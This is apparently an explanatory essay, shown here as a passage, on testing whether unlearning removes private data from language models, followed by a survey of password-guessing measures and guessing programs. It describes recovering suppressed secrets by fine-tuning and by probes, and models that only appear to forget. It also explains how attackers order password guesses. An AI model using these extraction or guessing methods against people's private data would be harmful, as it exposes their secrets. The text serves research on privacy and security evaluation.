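| Training to give a refusal | 0.00 | 30.61 | 65.98 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 18.32 |

After fine-tuning, models treated with 17 of the 19 methods revealed more than half of the details, far more than the 50 examples could have contained. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because some models, including those treated with gradient ascent, got ten passes over the examples, while the two reference models got three. Models treated with negative preference optimization also got three, and their recovery rate was nearly as high as without unlearning.

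The model trained without the emails provides a *never-trained baseline*, the success rate a guesser would have without a model trained on the secrets. This baseline is 13.14%, well above zero, perhaps because 50 examples are enough to teach a model how a company forms its addresses. LLaMA's original training may also have included the Enron emails, which are public. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's fictional authors, which avoids that problem. The baseline after fine-tuning was 2.13%, while the model treated with negative preference optimization still revealed 38.10%.

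Chen and colleagues call this *shallow forgetting*. They report that for 15 of the 19 methods, the recovery rate rose by more than 50 points between the direct question and the fine-tuned model, but the rate for the untouched model also rose by 46 points. The comparison with the never-trained baseline is therefore better evidence that something remained.

It is harder to establish where in the model the private details remained. Chen and colleagues compared each layer's representations before and after unlearning, on a scale where 1 means no change. Negative preference optimization left the similarity above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28, where it dropped sharply. So the method mostly changed the last few layers, and the earlier ones could still process the private details much as before. Gradient ascent also suppressed the four fifths of the details it hadn't targeted, reducing direct recall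 of them to 0.43%. The researchers attribute this to overlap in the weight changes that different people's details require. The model may also have learned to avoid answering a certain kind of question, which fine-tuning could easily reverse.

None of the 19 methods suppresses only a chosen fragment, and they don't include REVS or Proactive Privacy Amnesia, so the recovery rates may not apply to those two. The results do show that a near-zero recovery rate on direct questions is poor evidence that a secret has been removed from the model.

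### Reading the hidden layers

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it can't show exactly what information the model contained beforehand. A more direct approach is to train a *probe*, a small separate program used to look for information in a layer's internal numbers.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a proof that a model's layers can contain information that doesn't show in its output. Suppose moving the last layer's list of internal numbers in some direction v raises every token's score by the same amount. Probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the output doesn't change. If the model encodes a secret along v, the full secret is in the list but has no effect on the output.

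The exact version allows the scores to change slightly unevenly:

information about the secret in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

Here ε measures how uneven the change in scores is, and μ is the average position along v for a given secret. Information means mutual information, which is how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof also gives a minimum, independent of ε, for the information in the internal list. An unlearning method could therefore remove the leakage in the output by bringing ε to zero, without erasing anything. The proof shows that hidden leakage is possible, but not that it occurs in practice.

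To look for suppressed information inside the model, the researchers trained a probe for each layer to generate answers from that layer's numbers. In one example, the correct answer to a question about a news story was 2005. After unlearning with each of three methods, the model answered 2004, 2001 and 2000 respectively, but a probe a few layers below the output produced 2005 every time. The researchers found similar leakage across sets of questions about invented authors, news and hazardous biology.

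The probes had a considerable advantage, though. The researchers trained them on 80% of the material the model was supposed to forget and tested them on the rest. For the invented authors, this means 400 questions about only 20 people, so some of a probe's success could have come from its own training. A probe trained the same way on a model that had never seen the material would show how much, but Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report one.

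Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, do make a comparison of this kind. Their probe has a narrower task: it distinguishes texts the model memorized from similar texts it didn't. They train it on some memorized texts and test it on others, so it can't succeed just by recognizing particular words. In one experiment, they took a small model that could recite nine planted secrets and trained it to imitate a model that had never memorized them. The probability of reciting a secret fell to 0.0026%, but the probe was still right 92.2% of the time. On the model that had never memorized the secrets, the probe's best score was 66.1%.

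The evidence from ordinary pretrained models is weaker. On Pythia-70M, a very small public model, the probe's accuracy was 0.929 before unlearning and between 0.857 and 0.929 after four unlearning methods. But Rupa and Andy calculated that with randomly shuffled labels, the best probe across five layers reached 0.929 at least one time in twenty. Even a reliable probe would only detect that a text was memorized, without recovering the text itself. Rupa and Andy leave connecting their probe with extraction to later work, and a signal for whole passages might not distinguish "wis" from another ending.

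REVS edits the hidden layers directly, which seems to help. For web addresses, the untouched Llama scored 36 out of 100 on resistance to an attack that inserts random characters into the prompt to find the targeted tokens. The score fell to about 14 after RMU or negative preference optimization, but rose to nearly 80 after REVS. However, Ashuach and colleagues tested only attacks that read a layer through the unembedding matrix. A probe can be trained to detect information in any form, and the researchers include probe-based tests of REVS in their future work.

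### Did the edit reach the right weights?

If researchers knew which weights stored a secret, they could check whether an unlearning method had changed them, but in an ordinary model nobody knows this for certain. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing in advance which weights would store the secrets. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights. Training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the eligible weights.

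They did this with models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights, then tested three unlearning methods: SimNPO, a simplified version of negative preference optimization, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which first choose which parts of the model to edit. For comparison, they also built an "oracle" that received the true locations and applied gradient ascent only there, with ordinary training on the details it should keep.

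The researchers scored the methods by estimating how often a randomly chosen weight that stored the targeted data showed more sign of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight that didn't store it. Chance is 0.5. All three methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52, and the oracle scored about 0.91. The test is severe because a method that edits whole components can't pick out individually scattered weights. But the researchers checked the precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the components those methods had edited, and found no improvement.

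The same experiments measured how many tokens of each secret survived. The smaller model still predicted this percentage of tokens correctly when it had the right tokens before them:

| Method | Email address | Phone number | Birth city | Driver's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 39.4 | 56.6 | 64.9 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

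So tokens can survive even when a method isn't designed to leave any. With MemFlex and SimNPO, the most tokens survived in email addresses, which makes sense if a model can predict parts of an address from the owner's name and common domains. Boglioni and colleagues chose email addresses as an example of predictable data and licence numbers as an example of unpredictable data. The oracle's 1.6% for email addresses is probably too low for a model that had never seen them, since such a model should still predict an occasional ".com".

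Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the treated models on other people's data and tried 200 times to extract each of 100 forgotten details. AlphaEdit and MemFlex generally leaked a lot. For email addresses, SimNPO leaked less and the oracle least of all, which supports the idea that changing the right weights makes forgetting last. But SimNPO resisted as well as the oracle for phone and licence numbers, despite almost never finding the right weights, so imprecise edits don't always leave a secret recoverable. Some of the leaked email addresses may also have been lucky guesses based on the name rather than memories, since the researchers made 200 attempts at each.

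### Suppressing more deeply, and what it costs

Methods can be made to reach further into the model, as RMU already does. In Chen and colleagues' tests, RMU came close to the never-trained baseline after fine-tuning, at 18.32% against 13.14%. But it also made the model much worse at other tasks, with its score on questions about news articles falling from 27.35 to 8.35.

Chen and colleagues found a better compromise by pulling the model's internal representations back towards those it had before learning the private details. Starting at layer 20, this reduced recovery after fine-tuning to 34.14% and left the news score intact at 27.70. Starting four layers earlier or later gave recovery rates of nearly 50%. The method needs a copy of the model from before it learned the secret. The researchers had one because they had added the Enron details themselves, but no such copy exists for an address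 that Llama memorized during its original training.

Reisizadeh and colleagues instead train probes during unlearning and penalize the model whenever the probes succeed. A short round of relearning afterward brought the overlap with the original news articles back to 26.8, compared with 41.5 for negative preference optimization and 56.3 before any unlearning. On the invented authors, the two methods both scored 20.4. The extra probes made training take two to three times as long and used 15% to 50% more memory. On a measure of how familiar a text looks to the model, where Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearning methods scored between −3 and −7, and the new method scored −104.6. A model that had never seen the text would presumably not score nearly that low, so the score could reveal which texts somebody had tried to erase.

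Rupa and Andy had a similar problem when they trained Pythia-70M to defeat their own probe. Their method made each token of the memorized texts about 26 times less probable on average and reduced general ability modestly. At the deepest layer, a new probe then classified every text wrongly, so reversing its answers would make them all correct. Probes that averaged over the whole text, which the method hadn't trained against, still reached accuracies of up to 0.979.

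LACUNA's oracle, which makes precise edits, lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 1.5 points when unlearning email addresses, compared with 28.8 points for SimNPO. To get this precision, a developer would have to identify the sensitive text before training and confine it to known weights, so the approach doesn't help with existing models.

Deeper suppression can't change q either, because a guesser who can work out "wis" and "avid" from the context doesn't need the model's memory of them.

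## Measuring how hard a secret is to guess

The probability q describes a single attempt. A guesser with more attempts can also try the second candidate on its list, the third and so on, so how hard a secret is to guess depends on how the probability is spread over all the candidates. Several measures summarize that spread as one number, but they can give very different values for the same secret because they assume attackers who behave differently.

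### Three measures of one password

Suppose Acme also sells a router with a default password. Half of the owners keep the default. The other half press a button, and the router picks one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) other passwords at random. An attacker who knows this should try the default first, because it has a probability of 1/2. The attacker can then try the others in any order, because each has a probability of 1/2²¹.

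To write the measures down, number the possible values from most to least probable, so that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on, and let lg stand for the logarithm to base 2. *Shannon entropy*, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is

H = −Σ pᵢ lg pᵢ

−lg pᵢ is the surprise of a single value in bits. It is 1 bit for the default password and 21 bits for each of the others. Shannon entropy is the average surprise, which is 11 bits here, although no password has a surprise close to 11 bits.

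*The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) explains that Shannon entropy corresponds to the average number of yes-or-no questions an attacker needs when each question can cover any group of values. Such an attacker could ask whether the router has the default password and, if not, whether the password is in the first half of the remaining list, then keep halving the list with each question. That takes one question for half of the owners and 21 for the rest, so 11 on average. Login pages only accept or reject one complete password at a time, so an attacker can't use them to ask about groups of passwords.

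*Guessing entropy* counts complete guesses:

G = Σ i × pᵢ

In *Guessing and Entropy*, Massey (1994) considers a codebreaker who has narrowed down the possible keys and must try the remaining ones one at a time, much like someone filling the gap in a partly suppressed secret. The formula gives the average number of guesses needed when the attacker tries the most likely candidates first and continues until one works. For the router, this average is about 262,145, but half of the owners' passwords are guessed on the first try and the other half take about 524,000 guesses on average.

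A few very strong secrets can make this average absurdly high. Bonneau gives the example of RockYou, a gaming website that leaked 32 million passwords in 2009. More than twenty of its users seem to have chosen random 128-bit strings. Those few passwords raise the guessing entropy of the whole collection to at least 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, a number with 32 digits, even though many of the others were very easy to guess.

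*Min-entropy* depends only on the most probable value:

H∞ = −lg p₁

The min-entropy is 1 bit for the router. This measure applies to an attacker who makes one guess and then gives up or moves on to another router. It is the most pessimistic of the measures, and for a secret with suppressed tokens it is easy to relate to q. If the best guess at "wis" and "avid" together is right a quarter of the time, the gap has a min-entropy of 2 bits, however many other endings are possible.

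The choice of measure hardly matters for a random key. When all N values are equally likely, the entropies all equal lg N, and the average number of guesses is (N + 1)/2. The 30 random characters of an Acme key come to 178 bits by any of these measures. The choice does matter for secrets that people make up, including most email addresses.

### When entropy and effort part ways

A second router has no default password and picks one of only 2,048 passwords at random. Its Shannon entropy is also 11 bits, which shows how little that measure can reveal about how hard a password is to guess.

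| | Default or random | 2,048 equally likely passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 11 bits | 11 bits |
| Min-entropy | 1 bit | 11 bits |
| Average number of guesses | 262,145 | 1,024.5 |
| Guesses per router to break half | 1 | 1,024 |
| Guesses per router to break three quarters | 524,289 | 1,536 |

The model with the default password is the better target for an attacker who wants to get into a few routers with few guesses, but an attacker who has to get into every router is better off with the other model, which never takes more than 2,048 guesses.

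Massey proved that entropy does set a floor under the average. Whenever H is at least 2 bits,

G ≥ ¼ × 2ᴴ + 1

For both routers, this guarantees an average of at least 513 guesses. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it is of little use to owners who kept the default. Entropy sets no comparable upper limit on the average. Suppose that all but one in a million owners keep the default, and the exception gets one of about two billion other passwords. The entropy is then about 0.00005 bits, which suggests there is almost nothing to guess, yet the average is 1,001 guesses. Massey showed with examples of this kind that the entropy can shrink towards zero while the average stays as high as one likes.

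Pliam studied attackers who are satisfied with breaking some fraction of the secrets. *The Disparity between Work and Entropy in Cryptology* (Pliam, 1998) called the idea that entropy indicates work a common misconception, and *On the Incomparability of Entropy and Marginal Guesswork in Brute-Force Attacks* (Pliam, 2000) made the case more general. Bonneau summarizes this and related proofs as showing that, for any success rate below 100%, a secret's Shannon entropy can exceed the attacker's real workload by any number of bits. For example, if the router's button chose among 2²⁵⁴ passwords instead of 2²⁰, the entropy would be 128 bits, a respectable strength for a cryptographic key, but an attacker would still get into half of the routers with the first guess.

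Entropy is more informative alongside a measure of spread. *Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen* (Glaser, 2025) uses the entropy and the variance of the surprise to approximate the number of guesses needed to reach a fixed success rate. The result is asymptotic, so it may not be very informative about one short string. But variance is still worth measuring because it distinguishes the two routers. The second router's passwords all have a surprise of 11 bits, while the first router's have either 1 or 21.

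Partly suppressed email addresses could easily resemble the first router. Suppose half of a company's staff have addresses built from their names in the standard way, and the other half chose nicknames that nobody could predict. The average number of guesses needed would be enormous, even though half the staff would have almost no protection.

### Attackers who stop early

Real attackers give up on difficult accounts, so Bonneau argues for measures that include the point at which they stop. The simplest is the *success rate* within β guesses:

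λ_β = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β

This measure describes an attacker limited to a fixed number of guesses, such as ten attempts at a login page. It is also the chance of breaking one randomly chosen account, so it applies to a single target as well as a large collection. On the first router, λ₁ is 50%, and λ₁₀ is only about 0.0004 percentage points higher.

The *α-work-factor* turns the question around and gives the smallest number of guesses per account that breaks a share α of the accounts:

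μ_α = the smallest j for which p₁ + p₂ + … + p_j ≥ α

The last two rows of the table above are work factors, which can mislead when given for only one value of α. For the first kind of router, raising α from 50% to 51% increases the work factor from one guess to 20,973.

The work factor slightly exaggerates the labour, because an attacker stops guessing at an account once a guess succeeds. Bonneau's own measure, *α-guesswork*, corrects for this:

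G_α = (1 − λ) × μ_α + Σ i × pᵢ, with the sum running from 1 to μ_α

Here λ is the share of accounts that an attacker breaks with up to μ_α guesses at each, which can be slightly more than α. The first term covers the accounts that remain unbroken after all μ_α guesses, and the sum covers the ones the attacker breaks. To break three quarters of the first kind of router, an attacker must be prepared to make 524,289 guesses at each but will make 196,609 on average. When α is 1, the formula becomes guessing entropy.

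Bonneau converts all three measures into bits by asking how long a random key would have to be to do equally well against the same attacker. For the success rate, the conversion is

bits = lg(β / λ_β)

Ten guesses break half of the first kind of router. They would also break half of a set of devices with 20 equally likely passwords, so the router offers lg 20, or 4.3 bits, against an attacker who makes ten guesses. The corresponding work-factor formula gives 1 bit for an attacker who wants half of the routers and 19.4 bits for one who wants three quarters. A secret's strength in bits therefore depends on the attacker.

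### Seventy million Yahoo passwords

To apply these formulas to real passwords, Bonneau needed to know how many people share each password, but not what the passwords were. He couldn't have gotten these counts from a well-run service's stored data. Such a service keeps only a *hash* of each password, a code that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse, and it mixes in a different random value for each user so that identical passwords get different codes.

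Bonneau instead worked with Yahoo to count passwords as people logged in. A server in front of the login system combined every password with the same long secret value and hashed the result. Identical passwords therefore produced identical codes, which the server could count. The researchers destroyed the secret value before the analysis, so nobody could later test guesses against the codes. The server also kept separate counts for 328 groups of users, such as German speakers or people over 55. It did not record each person's characteristics together, because a detailed profile might have identified someone. The collection ran for 48 hours in May 2011 and covered 69,301,337 users.

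The table below gives the results in bits, alongside those for RockYou and for Battlefield Heroes, another gaming site whose passwords leaked. The last two columns use α-guesswork.

| | One guess | Ten guesses | A quarter of accounts | Half of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 6.5 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 21.6 |
| RockYou | 6.8 | 8.9 | 15.9 | 19.8 |
| Battlefield Heroes | 7.7 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 20.0 |

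Bonneau's rule of thumb is that passwords provide about 10 bits of security against an attacker who tries a few popular guesses on many accounts, and about 20 bits against one who can make unlimited guesses and wants to break into half of the accounts. The first figure slightly overstates the security. Ten guesses at a 10-bit key succeed about 1% of the time, but 1.08% of Yahoo users had the most common password, and 9.1 bits corresponds to a success rate of about 1.8% with ten guesses.

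Bonneau's work factors, converted back into guesses, imply that a list of about 55,000 passwords would break a quarter of the accounts, about 2.1 million would break half, and about 106 million would break three quarters. The estimates for the larger shares depend on a statistical model of rare passwords, because 42.5% of the users had a password that nobody else in the sample had. A sample of 69 million people was too small to estimate the Shannon entropy or the guessing entropy, both of which kept rising as the sample grew. The partial measures are more practical as well as more relevant, because they depend mainly on the common passwords.

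Differences between groups were surprisingly small. People who had stored a payment card by using Yahoo's shopping service were better protected against ten guesses, at 10.5 bits, but not against an attacker aiming for half of the accounts. A registration form with a six-character minimum and a strength indicator made almost no difference to the ten-guess figure and added about one bit to the others. Attackers also did not need to know much about their targets. With 1,000 guesses, using the most popular passwords across all of Yahoo instead of a list tailored to the users' language never reduced the success rate by more than a factor of 2.2.

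These figures are for an attacker who knows exactly how popular each password is, so a real attacker with an imperfect list would do worse. They also leave out anything the attacker knows about an individual. That matters more for email addresses than for passwords, because knowing the owner's name changes the whole list of likely addresses, while "123456" is a decent password guess for anyone.

### Online and offline guess budgets

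An attacker may get ten guesses or ten trillion, depending on how they can check them. In an *online* attack, each guess goes to the real service, which can slow the attacker down or lock the account. In an *offline* attack, the attacker tests guesses on their own computers, typically against a stolen file of password hashes, and the service can't intervene.

Limits on online guessing vary a lot. Bonneau cites recommendations of three and ten guesses, and notes that many services set no limit. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires a service to disable a login method after at most 100 consecutive failures on an account. Someone with 100 tries at a random six-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of success. NIST balances such risks against the trouble of restoring access for people who lock themselves out. Without a limit, an attacker making one guess every ten seconds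 would get through 50,000 in about six days.

In *Pushing on String*, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot assume that a defender should expect at most a million guesses per account in an online attack, and at least 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) in a serious offline one. They stress that both numbers are coarse. An attacker they had imagined in earlier work, with 1,000 graphics processors each making a billion guesses a second for four months, would manage closer to 10¹³ per account if the guesses were spread over a million accounts. But their argument depends less on the exact figures than on the huge gap between them, because they consider extra strength within that gap wasted. A password that survives ten trillion guesses is no safer in practice than one that survives ten million, since either would withstand an online attack and fall to an offline one.

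| Attacker | Guesses per account |
|---|---|
| Online, strict limit | 3 to 10 |
| Online, NIST's maximum | 100 |
| Online, no limit, six days | 50,000 |
| Online, upper estimate | 1,000,000 |
| Offline, lower estimate | 100,000,000,000,000 |

An Acme key with four suppressed characters has 14.8 million possible completions, which puts it in this gap. An attacker with 100 online guesses has about a one in 148,000 chance, and even a million guesses would succeed only 7% of the time. An offline attacker can try every completion and recover the key. Suppressing eight characters leaves 218 trillion possibilities, which seems just about enough against the 10¹⁴ guesses available to an attacker who divides the effort among a million accounts. The same 1,000 processors aimed at one key would try all 218 trillion in under four minutes, provided each guess was as fast to test as in the estimate. Services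 can make guesses slower to test by using a deliberately slow hash.

An offline attack needs something to test guesses against. In *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* (2014), the same three researchers found that offline guessing played a part in only a minority of the breaches reported at the time and happens in more limited circumstances than people generally believe. A language model that has memorized part of a key doesn't by itself make an offline attack possible, because it can suggest a completion but can't reliably confirm it.

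Other secrets fit this division less well. A login page counts wrong passwords against David Lewis's account, but a wrong guess at his email address doesn't point to his account, so the page can't count it against him. A guesser can test a phone number by calling it, but this is slow and conspicuous. Guessing budgets for such secrets need separate estimates, and the password figures give only a rough idea of the range.

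The share of secrets that matters also differs between a company network and a language model. *Pushing on String* argues that an attacker with a tenth of the passwords on a company network already has nearly everything, so the strongest passwords add little to the company's security. For someone who asks for their address to be removed from a language model, the useful figure is the chance that an attacker can guess that address within the budget, regardless of how many other addresses are guessed.

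### Why standards stopped counting characters

For years, official advice skipped the question of what people actually choose. The US standard of 2006 estimated the strength of passwords from the rules that people had to follow when creating them:

- 4 bits for the first character
- 2 bits each for the next seven
- 1.5 bits each for the ninth to the twentieth, and 1 bit for any after that
- 6 bits for requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters
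- up to 6 bits for rejecting dictionary words

An eight-character minimum was therefore rated at 18 bits, or 30 with both bonuses. The standard then treated the total as if it were the length of a random key. Its lowest security level allowed an attacker a one in 1,024 chance of success, and it limited guesses to the number that would keep the risk that low under the formula.

Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, tested this on the RockYou leak. They ranked five million of the passwords by popularity and used the list to attack a separate set of a million. These are the results for the lowest security level:

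| Minimum length | Bits under the standard | Guesses allowed | Accounts broken | Accounts the standard expected to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 | 64 | 3.21% | 0.097% |
| 8 | 18 | 256 | 6.04% | 0.097% |
| 9 | 19.5 | 724 | 7.19% | 0.097% |
| 10 | 21 | 2,048 | 7.12% | 0.097% |

The standard underestimated the losses by a factor of 33 to 74. The error was larger for longer passwords because the standard counted the extra characters as added strength and therefore allowed more guesses. Banning the 50,000 most popular passwords helped a good deal, but the attack still broke 0.848% of the accounts within the permitted guesses, almost nine times the target.

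The formula was also wrong in the other direction. It implied that 65,536 guesses would break every password with at least seven characters, but 50,000 guesses broke only a little over a quarter. No adjustment to the bits per character could fix both errors, because the formula treats every guess as equally likely to succeed, while the first few guesses at passwords that people choose are far more likely to succeed than the rest.

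RockYou didn't impose these minimum lengths, so Weir and colleagues simulated them by discarding shorter passwords. But people who freely choose a ten-character password may differ from people who are required to. Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues (2012), in *Guess again (and again and again)*, avoided this problem by paying participants to create 12,000 passwords under seven sets of rules. They then calculated each password's *guess number*, the number of guesses a program trained on other passwords would need to reach it.

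Two of the policies were worth 30 bits each under the old standard. One required 16 characters of any kind. The other required only eight, but they had to include a capital, a lowercase letter, a digit and a symbol, and the password couldn't be based on a dictionary word. After a billion guesses, the program had found 9.5% of the 16-character passwords and just 1.4% of the complex ones. By the time it had run out of candidates, it had found 14.6% of the long passwords and 26.4% of the complex ones. So the better policy depends on the guess budget, and a single rating of 30 bits couldn't have been right for both. (Long passwords were rare at the time and the program wasn't designed for them, which may have flattered the 16-character policy.)

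People also respond to rules in predictable ways. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, the explanatory appendix to the current standard, gives the example of someone who wants to use "password" and, when required to include a capital, a digit and a symbol, chooses "Password1!". The formula would add six bits for meeting these requirements. According to the appendix, entropy is easy to calculate when the distribution is known but difficult to estimate for passwords that people choose.

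NIST therefore no longer assigns bits to characters, and it forbids services from demanding mixtures of character types. It still requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only protection for an account, but this minimum is not an estimate of how many guesses an attacker would need. Services must also reject passwords that appear on a list of common or compromised ones, and limit the number of attempts.

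Counting combinations can also overstate how hard suppressed tokens are to guess. Seven random lowercase letters have about 8 billion combinations, but a guesser can work out "wis" and "avid" from David Lewis's name.

Bonneau's method can't supply the missing number either. It counts how many people chose each password, which works because many people share one. Every working email address is unique, so each would have a count of one. Measuring how guessable an address is requires a program that can give sensible probabilities to strings it has never seen. Kelley and colleagues used such a program for passwords. If a program lists its guesses from most to least probable and gives the true secret a probability of p, the secret is at position 1/p or earlier, because every candidate above it is at least as probable and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A poor guessing program will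 still make a weak secret look strong, so the guess number shows only how well the secret resists that program.

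## Password guessers that learn structure

In the RockYou leak, 36% of users had a password that nobody else had. By a rule of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, described in *A Study of Probabilistic Password Models* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2014), roughly the same share of new users would choose a password that isn't in the leak. An attacker who only tries leaked passwords would never guess theirs. Guessing programs therefore learn from the pieces that passwords share, such as words, runs of digits and pairs of letters. They can then estimate the probability of a password that isn't in the leak and use it to decide when to try that password.

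### Words, digits and symbols

Attackers have long worked from dictionaries. John the Ripper, a free password cracker, takes a list of words and applies rules such as "add a digit". The hard part is deciding which rules to try first, because adding every two-digit number to 800,000 words takes 80 million guesses. In 2009, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues replaced the hand-picked rules with probabilities learned from leaked passwords (*Password Cracking Using Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*).

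Their program splits each leaked password into runs of letters (L), digits (D) and symbols (S), and counts how often each pattern occurs. The invented password biscuit83 has the pattern L7D2, which means seven letters followed by two digits. The program also counts how often each run of digits or symbols occurs among runs of the same length. The result is a *probabilistic context-free grammar*, a set of rules for building strings in which every rule has a probability. To get the probability of a password, the program multiplies the probabilities of the rules that build it:

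P(biscuit83) = P(L7D2) × P(biscuit | L7) × P(83 | D2)

Suppose that a tenth of passwords have this pattern, that 1% of seven-letter runs are "biscuit" and that 5% of two-digit runs are "83". The probability is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. With made-up figures for three other candidates, the guesser would try them in this order:

| Candidate | Pattern | Word | Digits | Probability |
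|---|---|---|---|---|
| biscuit | 0.03 | 0.01 | none | 0.0003 |
| biscuit83 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| wombats83 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0000025 |
| biscuit47 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |

About 800 billion passwords consist of seven lowercase letters followed by two digits, but biscuit83 is among the first 20,000 in the list, even if nobody in the leak used it.

Real counts are just as lopsided. In the passwords that Weir and colleagues analysed, 51% of the single digits were a 1. They didn't have enough data to learn how popular each word was, so they took words from a separate dictionary and treated all words of the same length as equally likely. In the example, a probability of 0.01 for "biscuit" would mean that the dictionary had 100 seven-letter words.

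The multiplication assumes that people choose the digits independently of the word, which is often wrong. Someone who uses a child's name may well add the child's birth year, but the grammar would give that year the same probability after any other word of the same length.

Weir and colleagues tested the method on 67,042 passwords that an attacker had collected with a fake MySpace login page. They trained the grammar on half the passwords and tried to guess the other half, giving it the same dictionaries and number of guesses as John the Ripper (about 38 million in one test). The grammar found 28% to 129% more passwords than John the Ripper, depending on the dictionary. When they trained it on passwords from Finnish websites instead, its advantage on the MySpace passwords shrank to 11% to 96%.

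The grammar did slightly worse than John the Ripper on 7,480 very simple passwords from another site. It had learned from more complicated passwords, so it used many of its guesses on elaborate variations, while John the Ripper tried plain words first. A structural prior therefore has to suit the people whose secrets are being guessed. Learning one doesn't take much data, though. A grammar trained on only 100 MySpace passwords did about as well as John the Ripper.

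*On Semantic Patterns of Passwords and their Security Impact* (2014) describes a grammar that refines the earlier categories by also sorting words by meaning, so it can learn which kinds of words people tend to combine. With 3 billion guesses, it found about 67% more passwords from a LinkedIn leak than the leading method of the time, and 32% more from the MySpace leak.

### One character at a time

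A *Markov model* predicts each character of a password from the few before it, without needing to divide the password into segments. In *Fast Dictionary Attacks on Passwords Using Time-Space Tradeoff*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2005) reasoned that a password people can remember will probably resemble words in their own language, even if it isn't in a dictionary. They scored strings of letters by how common their letters or pairs of letters are in English, and discarded those that scored below a threshold. They combined this filter with about 70 common formats, such as letters followed by digits.

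This left about 2 billion candidates, which included 96 of 142 real passwords (67.6%) from a password-recovery company. A search of about the same size through short strings of lowercase letters and digits found 39 (27.5%). Many of the passwords were very short, but the filter also did better on the 79 with at least six characters, finding 33 while the other search found 10. The sample was tiny, and the researchers had access to the passwords when they wrote the list of formats, although they say they took care not to use specific knowledge of them. They called for a larger test.

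Their filter only separates plausible strings from implausible ones. That is enough for an attacker who can search all 2 billion, but someone with 1,000 guesses also needs to know which of them to try first. Later Markov guessers keep the probabilities and learn them from leaked passwords:

P(next character | context) = times the character follows the context / times the context occurs

A model of *order* n always predicts the next character from the previous n characters. If "lew" occurs 1,000 times in the training data and is followed by "i" in 700 cases, a model of order 3 gives "i" a probability of 0.7 after "lew". The probability of a password is the product of the probabilities of its characters.

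The product also has to include the probability that the password ends after its last character. Without it, "passwor" would always rank at least as high as "password", because multiplying by another probability can't make the result larger. Ma and colleagues add an end symbol to every password. Since people rarely stop after "passwor", the end symbol is very improbable there, and "password" ranks higher.

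Longer contexts give better predictions when there is enough data, but most long contexts are rare. If a character never followed a certain context in the training data, the formula gives it a probability of zero, which makes the whole product zero, and the guesser never tries the password. *Smoothing* avoids this by reserving some probability for unseen characters. Ma and colleagues add 0.01 to the count of each of the 95 characters on a standard keyboard. After a context that occurred ten times, an unseen character then gets a probability of about 0.0009. Another solution, *backoff*, uses the longest context that is common enough to be reliable. After "passwor" the model can use all seven characters, but after "!W}ab" it predicts better from "ab" alone.

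### Producing the list in order

A guesser that can compute the probability of any string still needs a way to list strings from most to least likely, because there are far too many to score and sort. When Weir and colleagues first tried something like this with their grammar, their program had to generate and sort over a hundred gigabytes of data before making its first guess.

A Markov guesser can skip most of this work. Adding characters never makes a string more probable, so if the beginning of a string is too improbable, the program can ignore everything that starts with it. Ma and colleagues' program finds all the passwords above a certain probability, then lowers the limit and searches again. They observed that halving the limit roughly doubles the number of passwords. *OMEN* (Ordered Markov Enumerator), by Duermuth, Angelstorf and colleagues, groups candidates into bands of similar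 probability and works through the bands from most to least probable.

Ordering the guesses takes extra computing time, which is worthwhile when each guess is slow to test, as at a login page or against a deliberately slow hash. Against a fast hash, a cruder program that produces guesses more quickly can find more passwords per hour. Few people trying to complete an email address can test candidates as quickly as a fast hash allows, so the order of their list probably matters a great deal.

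### Grammars against Markov models

Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches on six leaks containing about 60 million passwords, half from American websites and half from Chinese ones. In the comparison they considered most important, they trained the models on RockYou and tested them on about 696,000 passwords from Yahoo and phpBB, a maker of forum software. After about a million guesses, the best Markov models found significantly more passwords than the grammar.

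Generating 10 billion guesses took about a day and covered 30% to 70% of the passwords in the researchers' tests. To study the rest, they calculated the probability that each model gave to the real passwords, which took less than 15 minutes for 10 million of them. Weir and colleagues' grammar, with one of its original dictionaries, gave just over half of the Yahoo and phpBB passwords a probability of at least 2⁻⁸⁰, an extremely low threshold. Taking its words from the RockYou passwords instead raised the share to around 75%. The remaining passwords mostly contained a pattern, word or number missing from the grammar, so it gave them a probability of zero. A Markov model with backoff did best at almost every probability level.

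The choice of training data mattered too. Lowercase letters made up 69% of the characters in the American leaks but 31% in the Chinese leaks, while digits made up 27% and 68%. Ma and colleagues scored the models on the easier 80% of the test passwords, with a lower score meaning that a model had assigned those passwords higher probabilities. On the Yahoo and phpBB passwords, the backoff model scored 22.9 after training on RockYou and 27.0 after training on the Chinese leaks. An attacker guessing a company's email addresses would presumably also do better with examples from that company than with a general collection.

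### Neural networks and language models

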